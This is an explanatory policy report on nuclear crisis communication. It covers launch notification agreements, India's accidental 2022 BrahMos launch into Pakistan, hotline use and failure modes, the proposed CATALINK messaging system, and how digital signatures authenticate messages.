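Launch notices let warning crews compare what their sensors detect with planned launches. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and goes through risk reduction centers in the two capitals. An attacker could announce a test to disguise a real strike, but radar would soon show if the missile was heading somewhere else. Notices also have to reach the crews, and in 1995 one failed to do so in Russia.

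Russia has used this channel in wartime. In November 2024, it told the United States through the risk reduction center about 30 minutes before it first fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. That was less than the agreement's 24 hours, but the agreement may not cover the Oreshnik, which Russia calls an intermediate-range missile.

China and Russia signed a similar agreement in 2009. They had reason to want one because a Soviet missile had flown far off course and landed in China in September 1986.

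India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests and to keep launch sites 40 kilometers and impact areas 70 kilometers from the border. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles. Both governments usually comply, but the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) lists India's failure to announce a submarine-launched missile test among the lapses.

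| Pair | Direct lines | Launch notices | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Leaders (1963), risk reduction centers (1988) | Long-range ballistic missiles, 1988 | Neither has announced a withdrawal; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending notices |
| China and Russia | Leaders (1998), defense ministries (2008) | Long-range ballistic missiles and space rockets, 2009 | Extended in 2020 for ten years |
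| India and Pakistan | Army operations chiefs (1971), foreign secretaries (2004) | Ballistic missile tests, 2005 | Legal status uncertain |
| United States and China | Leaders (1998), defense ministries (2008) | No agreement | China gave some notice of a Pacific test in September 2024 |

The uncertainty about India and Pakistan began in April 2025, when Pakistan said it reserved the right to suspend all its agreements with India. The two governments still exchanged their yearly lists of nuclear facilities in January 2026.

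### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On the evening of March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. It was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that American intelligence lists as non-nuclear, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022).

The Pakistan Air Force said it detected the missile at 18:43:43 local time near Sirsa, 104 kilometers inside India. The missile crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody. Indian officials said it took off near Ambala, about 175 kilometers from where Pakistan reported first detecting it. The Federation of American Scientists considers Ambala the more likely launch site, because India has a known BrahMos base there and no known base near Sirsa.

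If so, the missile had been flying for at least three minutes before Pakistan noticed it. Pakistan's figures also don't fit together well. Officials put the speed at two and a half to three times the speed of sound, but by their figures the missile crossed 124 kilometers of Pakistan in 3 minutes and 46 seconds, an average of about 550 meters a second, which is less than twice the speed of sound. The missile may have slowed as it ran out of fuel, or the published track may be wrong.

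India knew almost at once that the launch was a mistake. Its air force shut down the other missile systems to prevent more launches, but nobody used the hotline between the two armies, according to Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). The foreign secretaries' line, set up to prevent misunderstandings, also went unused. Pakistan made the incident public on March 10, and India acknowledged it the next day, blaming a technical malfunction. On March 12 Pakistan asked why India had waited for Pakistan to announce the incident, and demanded a joint inquiry (Pakistan's Press Information Department, *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile*, 2022). India's own inquiry later found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them (Kadidal, *India fires three officers for accidental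 BrahMos launch*, 2022).

Meanwhile, Pakistan grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly kept frontline bases on high alert until March 14. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Pakistan also prepared to fire a similar missile at India, but held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong. No official has confirmed this.

A hotline call from India could have greatly changed Pakistan's estimate of the chance that the missile was an attack. Suppose Pakistani commanders had thought an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Indian officers would report a real accident and share the missile's flight path 60 percent of the time, while an attacker would give away that information only 3 percent of the time. A call would then have lowered the estimated chance of an attack from 50 percent to about 5 percent, while silence on an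 available hotline would have raised it to 71 percent.

This was a simpler failure than the one Fearon described. For two days India told Pakistan nothing, so Pakistan had no message to disbelieve. India has not explained its silence. Perhaps nobody on duty had the authority to call. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told a workshop in February 2026 that hotlines depend on governments deciding beforehand who may speak for them.

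The existing agreements did not require a call. A 2007 agreement obliges India and Pakistan to tell each other immediately about accidents "relating to nuclear weapons", which did not cover the BrahMos accident. That agreement may also have lapsed by then. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, runs for five years at a time, and the last extension the governments announced covered 2017 to 2022. If that extension followed the original date, it ended 16 days before the accident.

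The Stimson Center's memo proposes extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles, on the grounds that Pakistan would then have been better prepared. The change is sensible, but it would not have helped on March 9, because the launch was unplanned and could not have been announced in advance. A duty to report any missile that crosses the border by mistake, whatever its warhead, would address such accidents more directly.

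### The army line in May 2025

The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations, who run their armies' operations, speak regularly by hotline even when relations are bad. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director, said he tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart after the strikes of May 7, 2025, to explain what India had hit. By his account, Pakistan rebuffed him and said a severe response was inevitable.

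On May 10 his counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called him at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, according to India's foreign secretary. They agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Drone flights and shelling continued that evening, but the ceasefire held, and the two officers spoke again on May 12.

American officials had been pressing both capitals to stop, so the two armies probably used the line to carry out a decision their leaders had already made. The line was still useful, because a ceasefire needs an exact time and each side needs someone to complain to if the other breaks it. No public account shows either army using it to ask about the fake recording of a Pakistani nuclear alert or the rumored leak at Kirana Hills. The questions would have been easy to answer, although asking them might have been awkward.

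### How hotlines fail

Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, a report for the institute, describes four threats to crisis communication and matches each with a remedy.

| Threat | Example | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared rules for using the line | The American-Russian line in Syria | Voluntary rules, including an answer at any hour | Slow talks between governments that distrust each other |
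| Threats or deliberate silence | China's refusal to respond after the 2023 balloon incident | Regular use of the line, tied to events such as missile tests | May expose military activity |
| Impersonation with AI | Fake video calls from the mayor of Kyiv | Fingerprint, iris, face or voice checks on each device | Privacy, and differing national systems |
| Electromagnetic pulse or cyberattack | Sabotage that cuts communications early in a war | A hardened network with many alternative routes | Expensive, and rivals may find it threatening |

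Biometric checks seem the weakest of these remedies. Steins rates voiceprints as easy to misuse, and no government would willingly send a rival its leader's iris scan, though the sender's own device could check the leader and send a coded proof instead. Impersonation is also a greater danger on ordinary telephones than on a dedicated text line. On the night the missile landed in Przewodów in November 2022, Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, spoke for several minutes with a Russian prankster posing as the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Imitating Macron's voice was enough because the caller had already got through the president's switchboard.

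The first two threats are harder to fix, since no technology can make a government answer. In an August 2023 working paper, China took the position that communication should be improved only after wider security conditions had improved. Steins suggests that a neutral working group draft the rules, but a government that benefits from silence has little reason to follow them.

### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology's own design, CATALINK, grew out of a 2020 workshop. A leader would type a text message on a simple device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would choose its route, and a permanently active global network would relay it over several kinds of radio and other links. In *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), the institute says that a message would arrive within minutes.

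CATALINK's design is meant to address the risk that a rival has altered the equipment. Its code is public and deliberately short, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to show that it works as intended. Each state would build its own devices with parts from suppliers it trusts. The system would supplement existing hotlines and connect all its members to one another, which would help in a crisis involving several nuclear states.

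CATALINK is still a blueprint. Switzerland and Germany fund it, but it needs most nuclear-armed states to take part, and the brief lists no commitment from any of them. It would also be slow for a missile warning. If each message took one minute to write and two minutes to arrive, a question and its answer would take six minutes, about as long as a missile needs to coast between New Delhi and Islamabad. CATALINK would be more useful for stopping a war that had begun or for explaining a suspicious movement before anyone launched.

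In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology tested the need for such a system in Geneva, in an exercise with four fictional nuclear states whose undersea cables had failed. As more systems broke down, players could not tell deliberate deception from technical faults. They turned to social media and public speeches, which others doubted. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), the institute's report, identifies unequal information as one of the destabilizing factors. This supports the general argument, but the findings are preliminary, and an exercise built around failing communications was likely to show that communications matter.

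The institute returned to the subject in November with *Lost Signals* (Murphy, 2026), which examines whether leaders can still trust the hotlines that governments built after 1962 and recommends both political and technical changes.

### What a signature proves

Participants in Geneva wanted cryptographic proof attached to every message. The usual method is the digital signature, the same technique that protects provenance records.

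In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. The sender reduces the message to a hash, say 4, and raises it to the power of 7, which gives 16,384. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the signature. The receiver raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33 leaves 4. This matches the message's hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the message so that its hash was 5, the receiver would see that 4 and 5 did not match. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret key, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are much harder to split.

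Officials should exchange public keys in person before a crisis, since a forger could otherwise supply a false one. The receiver should include a new random number in each question, and the sender should repeat it in the signed answer, so that nobody can pass off a recording of a genuine "no launch" message as a current one.

A valid signature, like a provenance record, proves who sent a message but not that it is true. In February 2018, fighters including Russian mercenaries attacked an American position near Khasham in eastern Syria. James Mattis, then the US defense secretary, later told Congress that Russian commanders had assured the Americans that the attackers were not theirs. Nobody doubted that the assurance came from Russian commanders. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers, reportedly including dozens of Russians. Steins gives a different account of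 what appears to be the same clash, in which Russia warned the Americans to leave and misread their refusal.

Authentication therefore does little to make a denial of attack believable. It does more for an admission, since few governments would falsely confess to losing control of a missile, though one that had fired twenty might try to pass them off as an accident. It is most useful against forged threats, because a receiver can ignore any ultimatum without a valid signature, though a forger who had stolen the key could still sign one. It is also one of the few parts of verification capacity that a weak state can have in full, since checking a signature takes only a laptop and a key. Pakistan can do it as well as the United States.

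### Measures a state can take alone

A government can reduce the danger of its own mistakes without anyone else's agreement by allowing more time before a decision. The simplest way is to give up launch on warning. Extra time helps much more if the government can resolve alarms quickly. If operators take three and a half minutes on average, as Barrett and colleagues assumed, five more minutes cut the share of unresolved alarms by about three-quarters. If a poorly equipped government needs thirty minutes on average, the same five minutes cut that share by only 15 percent. Such a government gains more from planning to retaliate only after an attack lands, if its forces could survive one.

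A rule against acting on unverified material raises a similar difficulty. If it requires two independent sources, a government with one sensor can never satisfy it before impact. If the rule applied to every step, that government also couldn't protect itself against a real attack. It makes more sense to require confirmation only for steps that a leader cannot reverse. One doubtful report would then justify moving leaders to shelter or calling the rival, but not a launch. The rule also has to bind the people who pass on the order, since a president who can order a launch alone can ignore written guidance. For use earlier in the process, the European Leadership Network (2024) offers governments a checklist of open questions about risks from technologies such as AI and deepfakes.

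Governments accept human control of launch more easily than any other measure. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about nuclear use. That commitment guards against a machine that launches by itself, but not against a person who believes a false report. Agahi notes that AI can help operators recognize a faulty sensor, but may lack the political context to judge whether a launch is a threat. She cites the strike on the school in Minab as an example of what can happen when officers rely on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

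Physical precautions do not depend on anyone's judgment in the moment. The BrahMos that landed in Pakistan apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so India could not stop it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests the missile's guidance system may have held a wartime route but no final target, which would explain why it hit nothing important. Some states similarly aim their missiles at the open ocean in peacetime.

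Storing warheads apart from missiles would do more, because a false alarm could not then cause a launch within minutes. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that India always stores them separately in peacetime. But India increasingly keeps its missiles in sealed tubes, which allow warheads to stay attached, and former officials have reportedly said that India could release some weapons within seconds or minutes. Pakistan would probably respond by keeping its own missiles readier to fire.
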